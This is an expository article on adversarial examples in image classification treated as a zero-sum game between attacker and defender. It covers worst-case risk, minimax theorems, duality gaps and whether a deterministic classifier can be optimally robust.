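# Whether a deterministic classifier can be optimally robust to adversarial examples: the game between attacker and defender

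## Adversarial examples as a zero-sum game

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An email filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, usually an image whose pixel values have been changed too little for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these "evasion" attacks, in which the attacker changes the input but does not alter the trained model.

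Most of the many proposed defences against adversarial examples either fell to later attacks or required too much computation, as Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues noted in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). This raises the question of whether any classifier is optimally robust, meaning that no other classifier does better when each faces the worst attack against it. In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues used game theory to study this question. They concluded that no deterministic classifier is optimal if the attacker incurs a small penalty for moving inputs. A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label, while a randomized classifier draws its label at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Other assumptions about the attacker lead to the opposite answer, so the rules of the game need to be stated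 exactly.

### Worst-case risk

Each input x has a true label y, and the pairs (x, y) follow some probability distribution. The 0-1 loss of a classifier h on a pair is 1 if h(x) differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the distribution is the ordinary error rate.

An attacker may move each input by a distance of up to ε, the attack budget, before it reaches the classifier. For images, researchers mostly measure this distance with ℓ∞, the largest change in any single colour value, or ℓ2, the straight-line length of the whole change. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, allows an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The attacker can therefore shift every colour value in a picture by up to 8 of its 255 steps. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255.

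The worst-case risk of h is its expected error rate when the attacker moves every input, within the budget, to a place where h gets it wrong if there is one:

R(h) = E[ sup of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here d is the distance and sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound. For the 0-1 loss, the supremum is 1 if the attacker can reach any point that h mislabels, and 0 if not. E averages this over the data. The literature usually calls the result "adversarial risk", but that name also covers several rival definitions, which Pydi and Jog (2022) compare in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. In the definition above, the input keeps its true label when the attacker moves it, so a picture of a cat still counts as a cat after the attack. Pydi and Jog also show that in ordinary Euclidean space the expectation exists for every measurable classifier. This needs proof because a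 supremum over infinitely many points can produce a function with no well-defined average.

A data set from Meunier and colleagues illustrates worst-case risk with points at only three locations on a line. Half the data is at 0 and has the label −, while a quarter is at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with the label +. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. A classifier that answers − between −1/2 and 1/2 and + everywhere else makes no errors on the untouched data, but its worst-case risk is 1 because the attacker can move the points at 0 to 1 and the outer points to 0. A classifier that always answers − gets the outer points wrong, so its error rate is 1/2 even without an attack. Its worst-case risk is also 1/2, because moving a point never changes its answer. No classifier has a lower worst-case risk, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where half of it has each label and any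 way of labelling 0 gets half of it wrong.

The same calculation is infeasible for a large neural network because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the supremum ranges over a continuous set with very many dimensions, and finding the best network is also a non-convex problem. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the errors, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% accuracy on unmodified images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its worst-case risk on those test images is therefore at least 24.72%, and a better attack might find more errors.

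### The players and the payoff

The defender picks a classifier h from some family, which may contain every classifier or only those that a particular network can express. The attacker picks a strategy a, which moves each input by at most ε to a point determined by the input and its true label. The payoff r(h, a) is the error rate of h on the moved data. The attacker tries to maximize this payoff and the defender tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this game as the starting point for many methods of training robust models.

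Authors differ on what counts as a single strategy for the attacker. Pinot and colleagues use one function per label, so all copies of an input with the same label move to the same place. Pydi and Jog, like Meunier and colleagues, let the attacker choose the distribution of the moved data, so half of the points at 0 can move left and the other half right. Once the defender has fixed a classifier h, this extra freedom does not help the attacker, because moving each point to its single worst location does just as well. The most the attacker can get against h is therefore the worst-case risk R(h) under either definition. The extra freedom matters when the attacker has to commit to a strategy before seeing the classifier.

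An attacker limited only by ε is a hard-budget attacker. A penalized attacker also incurs a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for the points it moves or the distance it moves them. The definitions below apply to both, but the examples all use a hard budget.

### Order of play

Suppose the defender commits first and the attacker replies after seeing the classifier. Each h then costs the defender R(h), and the best the defender can hope for is

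inf over h of ( sup over a of r(h, a) ),

where inf, the infimum, is the greatest lower bound. This number is the lowest worst-case risk. In the reverse order, the attacker commits to the moved data and the defender then fits a classifier to them, which gives

sup over a of ( inf over h of r(h, a) ).

The inf-sup is never smaller than the sup-inf. To see why, take any classifier h₀ and any attack a₀. Then

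inf over h of r(h, a₀) ≤ r(h₀, a₀) ≤ sup over a of r(h₀, a).

The left end does not depend on h₀ and the right end does not depend on a₀, so the inequality still holds after taking the supremum of the left end over a₀ and the infimum of the right end over h₀. This result is called weak duality. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan lecture notes, describes it as an advantage for whoever moves second, who can adapt to the other player's choice. The duality gap, inf-sup minus sup-inf, is the size of that advantage. If the gap is zero, the common number is the value of the game and the order of play makes no difference.

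The order of moves that fits a real attack depends on what the attacker knows. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) treats an attacker who can inspect or query the target model as moving second. An attacker who must build the attack on a stand-in model, without access to the target, moves at the same time as the defender. Worst-case risk assumes the better-informed attacker. NIST calls full knowledge of the system a very strong assumption, which analysts make mainly to test it against the worst case.

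### Equilibrium and matching pennies

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other player's given strategy. A pure equilibrium is a pair of unrandomized strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. When the attacker chooses a distribution of moved inputs, that whole distribution counts as one unrandomized strategy.

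The three-location data set has a pure equilibrium, in which the defender labels every point − and the attacker moves every point to 0, for a payoff of 1/2. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, because no other classifier does better when all the data is at 0, and moving the points differently would not change a constant classifier's output.

Many games have no such resting point. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, one player wins 1 from the other; if they differ, that player loses 1. With the attacker as the player who wants a match, the attacker's payoffs are:

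| | Defender: heads | Defender: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: heads | 1 | −1 |
| Attacker: tails | −1 | 1 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one of the two players would rather switch. The attacker wins 1 by matching the defender's choice if the defender commits first, but loses 1 if the attacker commits first, because the defender then picks the other side. The duality gap is therefore 2.

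Suppose the attacker shows heads with probability p. The expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the defender shows heads and 1 − 2p if the defender shows tails. One is the negative of the other, so the lower of the two is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only at p = 1/2. The same calculation for the defender gives 1/2. When both players flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy. This is a mixed equilibrium, one in which the players may randomize, and the value of the game is 0.

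The same structure appears in the three-location data set if the defender has only two classifiers, as in an example from Meunier and colleagues. One answers + only to the left of −1/2, and the other answers + only to the right of 1/2. Each has a worst-case risk of 1. The attacker can always make the outer points misclassified by moving them to 0, where both classifiers answer −. The attacker must move the points at 0 to one side, and this succeeds only if the classifier in use answers + there. If the defender flips a fair coin between the two classifiers for each input, half of the points at 0 are classified correctly, and the worst-case risk falls to 3/4, with 1/2 from the outer points and 1/4 from the points at 0. An attacker who splits the points at 0 evenly between −1 and 1 causes a risk of 3/4 against either classifier. So at equilibrium, each player again chooses between two options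 with probability one half. A randomized classifier that draws one of several deterministic classifiers for each input and uses its label is called a mixture.

However, randomizing helps here only because the defender has so few classifiers to choose from. If the defender could choose any classifier, the one that answers − everywhere would achieve 1/2 without randomizing.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a game with finitely many strategies always has a value if both players may randomize. *Zero-sum games* (2025) covers the theorem with worked examples. The game over all classifiers and all attacks has infinitely many strategies, so this guarantee can fail. The game may still have an approximate equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than some small δ by switching. Such a pair exists for every positive δ whenever the duality gap is zero, because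 each player can choose a strategy that guarantees a result within δ/2 of the value.

### Three questions that sound alike

It is easy to slide between the following:

- Does some deterministic classifier attain the lowest worst-case risk of all deterministic classifiers?
- Does the game have a pure equilibrium?
- Does randomizing bring the worst-case risk below what any deterministic classifier can reach?

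The question of attainment is whether some classifier reaches the infimum of the worst-case risk, so it concerns only the defender's side. An infimum need not be a minimum. For example, the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have infimum 0, but none of them is 0. Similarly, a sequence of classifiers could approach a worst-case risk that no classifier reaches. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions under which an optimal classifier exists. The extended version corrects two theorem statements from the conference paper.

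If the game has a pure equilibrium, the classifier in it is optimally robust, even compared with mixtures of classifiers. Let h₀ and a₀ form a pure equilibrium with payoff v. Since a₀ is a best response to h₀, the worst-case risk of h₀ is v. Since h₀ is a best response to a₀, every other classifier has an error of at least v against a₀, and therefore a worst-case risk of at least v. The same bound holds for a mixture, because its error against a₀ is an average of numbers that are all at least v.

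The implication does not run the other way. Fenaux and colleagues give a measured case. They ran attacks on dozens of models, some trained to resist adversarial examples ("defended") and some not, with the attacker building each attack on a stand-in model of either kind. For an attack called VNI-FGSM, the average error rates in percent were:

| Attacker's stand-in | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
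|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the attacker uses a defended stand-in and the defender uses a defended target. The error there is 29.47. It would fall to 15.68 if the attacker switched to an undefended stand-in and rise to 29.82 if the defender switched to an undefended target. ImageNet has no pure equilibrium because the best responses form a cycle. Against a defended stand-in, the defender prefers an undefended target, which gives an error of 34.84 rather than 36.41. The attacker then prefers an undefended stand-in, which raises the error to 58.16. The defender responds with a defended target, which lowers it to 30.01, and the attacker returns to the defended stand-in, which raises it to 36.41.

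The ImageNet defender still has a best deterministic choice, which is a defended target. Its worst-case error is 36.41, compared with 58.16 for an undefended one. Randomizing, with an undefended model used 21.53% of the time, lowers the error slightly, to 36.07. These are two-by-two games between averages over groups of models, so they cannot establish whether an optimal classifier exists among all possible ones. They do show that the lack of a pure-strategy equilibrium does not settle that question.

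Randomization can also fail to help the defender in a game without a pure equilibrium. One example is a version of matching pennies in which the defender may keep the coin in a pocket, and then nobody pays. This option guarantees the defender a payoff of 0, and no randomized strategy can guarantee a better result, because an attacker who flips a fair coin averages 0 against anything. But no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the attacker always shows heads, for example, the defender would do better by showing tails than by keeping the coin in the pocket. If the rules count the attacker's fair flip as a single pure strategy, the game does have a pure equilibrium, in which the defender keeps the coin in the pocket and the attacker flips. The classification game changes in the same way when the attacker may choose a distribution of moved inputs, so whether a pure equilibrium exists can depend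 on how an author defines an attack.

The University of Michigan notes prove that, in general, an equilibrium exists exactly when the duality gap is zero and both players have a strategy that attains their optimum. The defender can therefore have an optimal classifier even when there is no equilibrium, either because there is a duality gap or because the attacker has no optimal strategy.

### What an optimal classifier does not promise

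A deterministic classifier is optimal if no other deterministic classifier in the family has a lower worst-case risk, but it may still make many errors. Pydi and Jog point out that with two labels, the worst-case risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are closer than that, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier will mislabel one of them because it gives that point a single label.

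An optimal classifier is also not the best reply to every attack. If the attacker of the three-location data set does nothing, the optimal classifier, which answers − everywhere, gets half the data wrong, while the classifier with boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2 gets everything right. Pinot and colleagues write in their introduction that the absence of an equilibrium "entails that no deterministic classifier can claim to be more robust" than all others against any possible attack. This is true if "more robust" means beating every other classifier on every attack, but it is equally true of the three-location game, which has a pure equilibrium. If it means having the lowest worst-case risk, the claim does not follow from the missing equilibrium, as the ImageNet figures show, and needs a separate proof.

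## Why games with infinitely many strategies can lack an equilibrium

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers only games with finitely many strategies. If p is the list of probabilities with which the attacker randomizes, q is the defender's list and r(q, p) is the expected payoff, the theorem gives

max over p of ( min over q of r(q, p) ) = min over q of ( max over p of r(q, p) ).

The formula has max and min where the general definitions have sup and inf, so both players have strategies that reach their optimum, and those strategies form an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover the classification game, even for inputs on a line, because the attacker can move a point to any position within ε and the defender can put the classifier's boundary anywhere. Theorems for infinite games need extra conditions.

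### What the theorems require

A set of strategies is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is compact, but the set of positive integers is not, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, ... converges. If a player with a compact set of strategies keeps switching to better ones, some subsequence of them converges to a strategy the player can use.

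A player with a compact strategy set can still lack a best response if the payoff jumps the wrong way at the limit of a sequence of strategies. Semicontinuity prevents such jumps. The defender, who minimizes, needs a lower semicontinuous payoff, which may drop at the limit but not rise. The attacker, who maximizes, needs an upper semicontinuous payoff, which may rise at the limit but not drop. A player with a compact strategy set and the right kind of semicontinuity always has a best response.

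Convexity means that the average of two strategies is also a strategy. Matching pennies lacks this property without randomization, because there is no strategy between heads and tails. Letting the players randomize makes their strategy sets convex, since the average of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff guarantee a mixed equilibrium. His proof maps each pair of mixed strategies to the set of best responses to it and shows that some pair belongs to its own set. Some discontinuities in the payoff are harmless. RAND's *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* covers compact metric strategy spaces where the payoff is either upper or lower semicontinuous in both strategies jointly. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C.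 Payoff Functions*, required only that the strategy sets be compact and that the payoff be bounded on one side, upper semicontinuous in the maximizer's strategy, and lower semicontinuous in the minimizer's. The game then has a value, and each player can get arbitrarily close to it by randomizing over finitely many strategies.

Ky Fan's *Minimax Theorems* (1952) replaced convexity with a condition that makes sense even where strategies cannot be averaged. For the defender, the condition is that for any two strategies h₁ and h₂ and any weight t between 0 and 1, there is a strategy h₀ with

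r(h₀, a) ≤ t·r(h₁, a) + (1 − t)·r(h₂, a) for every attack a.

h₀ must do at least as well as the average against every attack, but it need not be the average itself. The attacker must meet the same condition with the roles reversed. If both conditions hold, the duality gap is zero as long as one player has a compact strategy set and the payoff is suitably semicontinuous in that player's strategy. That player also has an optimal strategy, but the other may not.

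*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) uses a different weakening, quasi-convexity, which requires that for every attack and every number c, the defender's strategies with a payoff of at most c form a convex set. Neither this condition nor Fan's implies the other. Sion's version also needs semicontinuity for both players, and the paper gives an example of what happens without it. Both players pick a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimizer picks 0 and the maximizer picks a number below 1/2, or if the minimizer picks 1 and the maximizer picks 1/2 or more. Otherwise the payoff is 1. With best play, the payoff is 1 if the minimizer moves first and 0 if the maximizer does. The only condition that fails is semicontinuity, and only at a single point: when the minimizer picks 1, the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as the maximizer's number reaches 1/2. With mixed strategies, this game behaves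 like matching pennies and has the value 1/2.

### Naming the larger integer

Suppose two players each name a positive integer, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other, with no payment for a tie. This game has no pure equilibrium, because a player who is not winning could always win by naming a larger number.

Randomizing does not help, because any probability distribution over the integers leaves very little probability for very large numbers (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021, *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*). If Alice names each positive integer n with probability 1/2ⁿ, Bob can name 11 and win unless Alice names 11 or more, which has probability 1/1,024. Against any other distribution, Bob can likewise find a number that is almost certain to win, and Alice can do the same to Bob. The player who moves second can therefore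 get an expected payoff as close to 1 as they like, and the duality gap is 2.

Suppose we add a strategy called "infinity", which beats every integer and ties with itself. The set is then compact, and the game has an equilibrium in which both players name infinity. But if infinity lost to every integer, nobody would want to name it and the gap would return, even though the set would still be compact. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) describes a similar example that Jean Ville gave in 1938, in which the players outbid each other with numbers from 0 to 1 and the payoff for bidding 1 makes it a bad choice.

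Holzman's *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) considers games that always end in a win or a loss. It proves that such a game and all its subgames (the games left after deleting some of the strategies) have a value exactly when no subgame is a copy of the larger-number game. The result does not cover the classification game, because the payoff there is an error rate, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

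### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game with compact strategy sets and no value. The maximizer picks x and the minimizer picks y, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is −1 when y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2, 0 when y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

A maximizer who commits first can guarantee 1/3 by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and no distribution guarantees more. Let p be the probability that x is below 1/2. If p is at most 1/3, the minimizer replies with y = 1, and the payoff is at most p. If p is more than 1/3, the minimizer picks y just below 1/2, above nearly all of the maximizer's numbers that are below 1/2. The payoff is then close to 1 − 2p, which is less than 1/3.

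A minimizer who commits first can keep the payoff to at most 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Again, no other strategy guarantees a lower payoff. To see why, let q be the probability that y = 1 and s the probability that y is below 1/2. The maximizer gets 1 − q from x = 1, at least q − s from x = 0, and close to 2(q + s) − 1 from x just below 1/2. If the first two are both less than 3/7, then q is more than 4/7 and s is more than 1/7, so the third is more than 3/7.

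The duality gap is therefore 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21. It arises because each player wants to choose a number just below 1/2 but above the opponent's numbers there, and the player who moves second can always do so. Choosing 1/2 itself does not give the same advantage, because the payoff jumps there. If the payoff on the lines y = x and y = x + 1/2 were 1 instead of 0, it would be upper semicontinuous and the game would have a value.

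Replacing the interval with a fine grid does not resolve the problem either. Aspect and Ewerhart found that the value is 2/5, which lies between the two bounds, when the number of grid steps is even and at least four. When the number is odd, the line y = x + 1/2 contains no grid points. The value is then 3/7 under the original payoff rule, and 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2 under different ways of restoring the line. The value 1/2 is above both bounds for the infinite game, so even a very fine finite approximation can give the wrong answer.

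### A gap, or an optimum that nobody reaches

The larger-integer game and the Sion–Wolfe game both have a duality gap. A game can lack an equilibrium even when the gap is zero. If the defender names a positive integer n and loses 1/n whatever the attacker does, the value is 0, but no integer achieves that value.

This second failure costs the defender almost nothing, since naming 1,000 comes within 0.001 of the optimum. A gap is a fixed loss for whoever moves first, and it also rules out approximate equilibria. Suppose neither player can gain more than δ by switching from the pair (h, a). Then

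inf-sup ≤ sup over a′ of r(h, a′) ≤ r(h, a) + δ ≤ inf over h′ of r(h′, a) + 2δ ≤ sup-inf + 2δ,

so the gap is at most 2δ. In the Sion–Wolfe game, at least one player can therefore always gain 1/21 or more by switching, whatever the two are doing.

Whether there is a gap can also depend on how the players may randomize. In an example by Harold Kuhn that Mertens reports, the maximizer picks a number x from 0 to 1. The minimizer picks a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 1/2, and the payoff is the function's value at x. The maximizer can guarantee 1/2 by picking x uniformly at random, and the minimizer can hold the payoff to 1/2 by picking the constant function 1/2. But if the maximizer may randomize over only finitely many numbers, the minimizer can choose a function that is zero at all of them, so the maximizer cannot guarantee more than 0. Mertens's theorem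 about finite randomizing does not apply here because the minimizer's set of functions is not compact.

### Testing the classification game

The attacker's side meets the conditions. Meunier and colleagues proved that the set of possible attacks is convex and compact when the attacker chooses a distribution of moved inputs. They make the 0-1 loss upper semicontinuous by treating a two-label classifier as a continuous score, positive for + and negative for −, and counting a score of exactly 0 as an error for either label. An attacker who moves a point onto the boundary therefore still causes an error.

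The defender's side is harder. Suppose a point at 0 has the label + and a classifier gives each point x the score x − t. The classifier gets the point right for t = −1/2, −1/3, −1/4 and so on. At the limit, t = 0, the score is 0 and the loss jumps from 0 to 1, so the loss is not lower semicontinuous in t. Counting a score of 0 as + would fix this case but create the same problem for a point at 0 labelled −, with t = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

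The set of deterministic classifiers is also not compact in any sense that makes error rates converge. For example, a sequence of classifiers can label the line in alternating stripes of + and −, each with narrower stripes than the last. On any data spread smoothly along the line, their error rates approach 1/2, the error rate of flipping a fair coin for each input, so their limit is a randomized classifier. This limit is much more robust than the striped classifiers. Once the stripes are narrower than ε, the attacker can always reach the wrong label, so the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 1/2 for the coin.

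The average of two different deterministic classifiers is a mixture, so it also falls outside the set of deterministic classifiers. Fan's condition requires only a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as the average against every attack, but there may be none. Suppose half the data is at −1 with the label +, the other half is at 1 with the label −, and the attacker can move each point by up to ε = 1. Let h₁ label every point up to and including 0 as + and every point beyond it as −, and let h₂ differ only by labeling 0 as −. One attack moves only the + points to 0, and another moves only the − points there. Each classifier has an error of 0 against one of these attacks and 1/2 against the other, so their equal-weight average has an error of 1/4 against both. Any deterministic classifier must give 0 a single label, so it has an error of at least 1/2 against one of the two attacks.

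Yet this game has a pure equilibrium. If the attacker moves all the data to 0, every classifier gets at least half of it wrong, and no attack makes h₁ get more than half wrong. The conditions in the minimax theorems are sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. Fan's condition holds when the defender may randomize, and Meunier and colleagues proved that the gap is then zero. Pydi and Jog note that Fan's theorem does not apply to deterministic classifiers with arbitrary decision regions, and they use other methods to analyse the game with two labels.

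### When worst-case risk is undefined

The payoff itself can also cause trouble. Let A be the region where a two-label classifier answers +. The attacker can make a point labelled − count as an error exactly when some point of A lies within ε of it. The set of all points within reach of A is the ε-expansion of A, and the worst-case risk is

P(−) · P(x is in the ε-expansion of A, given −) + P(+) · P(x is in the ε-expansion of the complement of A, given +).

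This makes sense only if both expansions have a probability. Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. An ε-expansion is a union of possibly uncountably many balls, one around each point of A. Pydi and Jog show that the ε-expansion of a Borel set can fail to be Borel, however small ε is.

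Two repairs keep the definition of worst-case risk. The first extends the probability distribution to more sets. The ε-expansion of a Borel set is always analytic, meaning that it is a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends consistently to the analytic sets. The second works in Euclidean space and uses Lebesgue measurable sets, a larger class than the Borel sets. The points closer than ε to a set A form an open set, and adding the points at distance exactly ε gives a closed set. The ε-expansion of A lies between these two sets. The points at distance exactly ε have total volume zero, because next to each of them is a ball of points that are closer to A. So the ε-expansion differs from this open set only by a set of volume zero, which makes it Lebesgue measurable.

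Some authors change the definition instead and use the closed set, which always has a probability. This can overstate what the attacker can do. If A is the open interval from 0 to 1 and ε = 1, the closed set contains −1, but every point of A is more than 1 away from −1. The two definitions agree when the data has a density. Another option is to allow only attacks that are measurable functions. Pydi and Jog prove that for Borel regions, under the extended distribution, this gives the same worst-case risk as the original definition.

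These measurability problems affect proofs about all possible classifiers, and Pydi and Jog write that neglecting them has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work. They do not affect an ordinary neural network with a continuous score, because its decision regions are open or closed and so have measurable expansions. Pydi and Jog's own equilibrium proof for Euclidean space relies on every measurable region having a measurable expansion, which fails in more general metric spaces, even with the extended distribution. For those spaces, they use a different argument to prove that the duality gap is zero if any two points have a midpoint, but this does not guarantee that an optimal classifier exists.

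## A penalized attacker leaves no pure equilibrium

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues proved that a deterministic defender and an attacker cannot reach a pure equilibrium if the attacker is penalized for moving points, however small the penalty. The general theorems on infinite games do not settle this question. The paper's proof works for every classifier that uses both labels and has a boundary the attacker can reach. Even without a pure equilibrium, the game sometimes has an optimal deterministic classifier.

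### The price of moving a point

The inputs are points in d-dimensional space, each labeled + or −. The defender chooses a continuous score whose sign gives the label, and a score of exactly 0 again counts as an error for either label. For each label, the attacker chooses a measurable function that moves each point by at most ε. Pinot and colleagues assume that ε is less than 1 and that the data has full support, meaning that each label has a nonzero probability of appearing in every region of the input space, however small.

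Pinot and colleagues first consider a hard-budget attacker, who can move each point by up to ε, and find a "trivial" equilibrium. If the two labels are two bell curves on a line, with the classifier's boundary halfway between them, the attacker moves every point towards the boundary by the full ε. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary stays where it was and neither player has a reason to change. Pinot and colleagues object that this attacker also moves points that the classifier already gets wrong, and points too far from the boundary for the attack to work. With a self-driving car, the attacker would be altering every image that the camera might receive on any trip. The equilibrium exists only because the attacker is not penalized for these useless moves.

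They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff:

penalized score = r(h, a) − λ·Ω(a), with λ between 0 and 1.

Ω(a) is either the mass penalty, which is the share of the data that the attacker moves, or the norm penalty, which is the average distance moved. The mass penalty represents an attacker who can send a limited number of queries to the classifier. The norm penalty resembles the objective of a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as a replacement for the limit on how far each point can move, but Pinot and colleagues keep both, so the attacker still cannot move any point further than ε. The penalty does not depend on the classifier, so the defender's best response to a given attack is still the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the data after the attack.

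### Why the best responses never meet

Take any classifier h that uses both labels, and consider how an attacker under the mass penalty treats a point labelled +.

- If h already gets the point wrong, leaving it alone earns the attacker 1, and moving it earns at most 1 − λ.
- If h gets the point right and makes no error on + points anywhere within ε, leaving it alone earns 0, and moving it loses λ.
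- If h gets the point right but the attacker can reach a place where h does not answer +, moving the point there earns 1 − λ, which is more than 0.

The attacker therefore moves a point only when this turns a right answer into a wrong one. The same holds under the norm penalty, where a successful move of length t earns 1 − λt, which is positive because λ and ε are both below 1. The attacker makes the shortest move that succeeds, which puts the point on the boundary, where the score of 0 counts as an error. Finding the nearest boundary point of a complicated classifier is hard, so Pinot and colleagues expect a practical attacker to aim for a point near the boundary. In practice, the two penalties would often lead to the same attack.

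The attacker moves every + point out of the strip of width ε just inside the region that h labels +, because each is close enough to push across the boundary. It moves no + points into the strip, because it only moves them to places that h does not label +. It leaves the − points in the strip where they are, because h already misclassifies them, and full support guarantees that there are some. After the attack, the strip contains only − points, but h still labels it +.

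A defender who knows this attack can reduce the error by relabelling the strip as −. This moves the boundary to the strip's far side, and the distance from the old boundary gives a continuous score for the new classifier. So h is not a best response to the best attack on h. The same is true of every classifier with such a strip, so none of them can be part of a pure equilibrium.

The result also holds if the attacker may split a point and send its parts to different places. For each part, the attacker faces the same choice between leaving it in place and moving it, so the strip still empties.

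### An example with two bell curves

Suppose half the data is labeled − and follows a normal distribution with mean −1, while the other half is labeled + and follows one with mean 1. Both distributions have variance 1. The budget is ε = 0.5, and the first classifier, h₁, has its boundary at 0.

Without an attack, h₁ misclassifies a + point if the point lies below 0, which has probability 0.159. The − points are symmetric, so the overall error rate is also 0.159. An attacker can make h₁ misclassify any + point below 0.5, which raises the error rate to 0.309.

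The attack has moved the + points between 0 and 0.5 left across the boundary and the − points between −0.5 and 0 right across it, so the region from −0.5 to 0 now contains only + points and the region from 0 to 0.5 contains only − points. The defender's best response, h₂, swaps the labels of these two regions, so it outputs −, +, −, + from left to right. The only remaining errors are + points below −0.5 and − points above 0.5, for an error rate of 0.067. This is lower than the error rate without any attack, because the attacker has sorted the points near the boundary by label.

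However, h₂ is easy to attack. It labels points − below −0.5 and between 0 and 0.5, and the attacker can move any + point below 1 into one of those regions. Since 1 is the mean of the + points, half of them are vulnerable, and the error rises to 0.500. The table also gives the scores under the mass penalty with λ = 0.1.

| Classifier and attack | Error rate | Share of data moved | Penalized score |
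|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, no attack | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| h₁, best attack on h₁ | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.294 |
| h₂, best attack on h₁ | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.052 |
| h₂, best attack on h₂ | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.472 |

A hard-budget attacker also gets 0.500 against h₂, so the penalty affects which points the attacker moves but not how many errors result. The best attack on h₁ scores 0.305 under the norm penalty, slightly more than under the mass penalty, because the attacked points only have to reach the boundary.

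In another round, the error falls lower and then rises higher than before. The defender's best response to the new attack has stripes all the way from −1 to 1 and cuts the error to 0.023, but the attacker's next reply raises it to 0.691.

Yet h₁, where the sequence began, is the optimal deterministic classifier. Under the mass penalty, the best attack earns 1 for every point that a classifier gets wrong unaided and 1 − λ for every further error that the attacker can cause. For any deterministic classifier, this gives

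penalized score = (1 − λ) × (worst-case risk) + λ × (error without an attack).

The boundary at 0 has the lowest error without an attack because it gives every point the likelier label. It also has the lowest worst-case risk, since a hard-budget attacker who shifts both curves inwards by 0.5 forces an error of at least 0.309 on any classifier. Because it minimizes both terms, no deterministic classifier can score below 0.294. The missing equilibrium means that the defender would switch away from h₁ if the attacker had to commit first, but no other deterministic classifier does better than h₁ when the defender has to commit first.

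Pinot and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about adversarial training, which is training a classifier on attacked inputs. They argue that it will never achieve a perfect defence, because once a classifier has adapted to one attack, a different attack becomes optimal. In the example, the optimal attack does change in this way. But a defender who seeks the lowest score against a fresh attack, instead of responding to the last one, has no reason to switch from h₁.

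### Constant classifiers and separated labels

Pinot and colleagues state their theorem for all classifiers in the game, but the proof in their appendix relies on a strip beside the boundary. The proof therefore doesn't cover a classifier that always answers +, which has no boundary. This classifier's constant score is continuous, and the rules allow it.

This exception matters when one label is more likely everywhere. Suppose 70% of the data is + and 30% is −, and both labels follow normal distributions centred on 0, with standard deviation 2 for + and 1 for −. The − density is highest relative to the + density at 0, where it is twice as high. Because + points are more than twice as common, + is the more likely label at every point. If the defender always answers +, the attacker cannot cause any new errors and does best to stay idle. If the attacker is idle, the defender does best to always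 answer +. These strategies form a pure equilibrium with an error rate of 0.3 for any λ, even though the data has full support.

A classifier that always outputs + is in equilibrium only if + is at least as likely as − everywhere. The attacker's only best response to this classifier is to do nothing, and if − were more likely in some region, the defender would then label that region −. So when the inputs fill all of d-dimensional space, the theorem holds unless one label is at least as likely as the other everywhere.

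The result also depends on the assumption of full support. If the two labels are more than 2ε apart, the defender can put the boundary midway between them and make no errors, even under attack. The penalized attacker then stays idle, and the game has a pure equilibrium. The strip beside the boundary is empty, so the defender gains nothing by relabelling it.

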